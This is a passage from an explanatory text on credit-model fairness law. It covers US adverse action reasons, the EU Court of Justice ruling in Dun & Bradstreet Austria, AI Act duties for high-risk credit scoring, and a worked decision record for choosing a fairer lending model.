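The new rule makes the lender's motives more important, because it covers proxies intended to favour a group as well as those intended to disfavour one. A critic could say the lender chose C to favour protected applicants. The lender could reply that postcodes and the application channel don't contribute to C's gap between groups, and that C doesn't need them for accuracy. The lender shouldn't hide that approval rates influenced the choice, since its own test results would show this.

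US lenders generally may not ask about race outside home lending, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep doing this to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise lenders on other laws.

### Reasons for refusing credit

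US lenders also have to explain individual refusals, a duty the 2026 rule did not change. A lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, so an explanation that names unused inputs would not meet the requirement.

The official interpretations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) accept more than one way to pick the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented example with a pass mark of 55 points:

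| | Income | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Average of people who just passed | 22 | 33 | 55 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 35 | 75 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 2 points on income and 8 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason for the denial. Income becomes the main reason if the comparison is with all applicants, because the losses are then 20 points on income and 10 on payment history. The choice of comparison group, or baseline, also affects SHAP values. A letter based on either comparison would be lawful, but the comparison with people who just passed would be more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time.

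Neither letter would show whether its model is fair. A letter from model A could correctly give the applicant's postcode as the main reason without revealing A's low adverse impact ratio.

### Duties in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the EU a right to information about automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right means for credit scores in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

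The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

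Such an explanation is easy to calculate for the earlier applicant whom model m refused with a score of −0.24. Income has a weight of 0.8, so an income 0.3 standard deviations higher would have raised the score to the cut-off. The applicant can understand that and perhaps check it, but learns nothing about how the model treats other people.

EU law separately restricts *indirect discrimination*, the counterpart of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A lender could hardly argue that model A is necessary when model C achieves the same aim.

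The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Developers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and make the systems appropriately accurate and robust. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which partly resolves the question that the CFPB left open for US lenders. Lenders that use these systems must also assess their effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of its main elements.

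The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The duties in the data protection regulation already apply, so lenders would still have to explain their decisions if the Act's duties were delayed.

### Guidance on model risk

Since 2011, US bank supervisors have also published guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. They expect a bank to document a model well enough for an outsider to understand how it works and its limits. People who did not build the model should test it and be free to challenge it, and the bank should keep monitoring it in use. Such reviewers would want to see evidence like the lender's test of the application channel. But the guidance is mainly about the bank's safety,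 and a model can pass such a review while treating one group much worse than another.

A feature-importance chart can help a lender with several of these duties by supplying reasons for a refusal or documenting how a model works. But the chart is not proof under any of them that the model is fair. The chart alone cannot establish whether there is disparate impact, which depends on what happens to applicants, or disparate treatment, which depends on how and why the lender treats them differently.

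### The decision record for model C

The lender can meet many of these demands with a single record, written when it makes the choice. It might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Models A, B and C, tested on 10,000 held-out applicants, 2,000 of them from the protected group |
| Accuracy | A 84.1%, B 84.0%, C 83.8%. Refused applicants' repayment is partly an estimate. |
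| Tolerance | One percentage point, set before testing. The 90% interval for A's lead over C is −0.1 to 0.7 points. |
| Adverse impact ratio | A 0.70, B 0.72, C 0.85. The 95% interval for C is about 0.81 to 0.89. |
| Stress test | With the application channel shuffled, accuracy is A 84.0%, B 79.5%, C 83.6%. |
| Checks on explanations | SHAP, inputs treated as independent. Shuffling confirmed B's reliance on the channel. The postcode reached the top three in 4 of 10 retrainings of C. |
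| Reasons for rejecting A | It approves 180 fewer protected applicants than C without a meaningful gain in accuracy. Postcodes contribute 0.07 to its gap in mean score. |
| Reasons for rejecting B | It loses 4.5 points of accuracy when the channel stops being informative, and its ratio is 0.72. |
| Still to do before launch | Measure C's ratio on fresh applicants. Give everyone the same channel and test again. Alter postcodes in C and check that its decisions barely change. |

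The reasons for rejecting A and B do not depend on the SHAP values. If those values turned out to be wrong, A would still have the lowest ratio and B would still fail the stress test. The lender used the explanations to decide what to check, and should record that use separately from the evidence for the decision.

A critic would notice that the lender considered only three candidates. The lender should either record why it stopped there or consider more. The ten retrained versions of C are the obvious next candidates, since they are already trained. The lender should also list every model it trained, including the unsuccessful ones, because this makes later fairwashing harder.

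The record also needs conditions for reopening the choice. Our lender might set these:

- C's adverse impact ratio falls below 0.80.
- C's accuracy falls more than one point behind that of another available model.
- The redesign of the application channels differs from what the lender tested.
- The lender retrains C, or changes its inputs or cut-off.
- Someone finds a tied model with a clearly higher ratio.
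- A court or legislature changes the law that applies to the lender's loans.

The condition on the ratio needs a large enough sample. Suppose 2,500 people apply each month, 500 of them from the protected group. Even if C's true ratio stays at 0.85, the monthly ratio will drop below 0.80 by chance about one month in nine. If the lender calculates the ratio from four months of applications combined, that chance is less than 1%. The lender could treat one low month as a reason to look more closely and a low four-month ratio as a reason to reopen the choice.

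Lawyers may advise against keeping such a record, because an opponent in court could ask for it. ECOA protects some voluntary self-tests from disclosure, but not statistics that a lender calculates from its own application files, so the approval counts for A, B and C would probably not be protected. The risk is greatest for a lender that finds a fairer tied model and deploys a different one. For a lender that deploys C, the benefits of the record outweigh the risk, provided the lender also keeps a copy of the exact model it approved. Applicants have up to five years to sue under ECOA, and by then the people who chose the model may have left.
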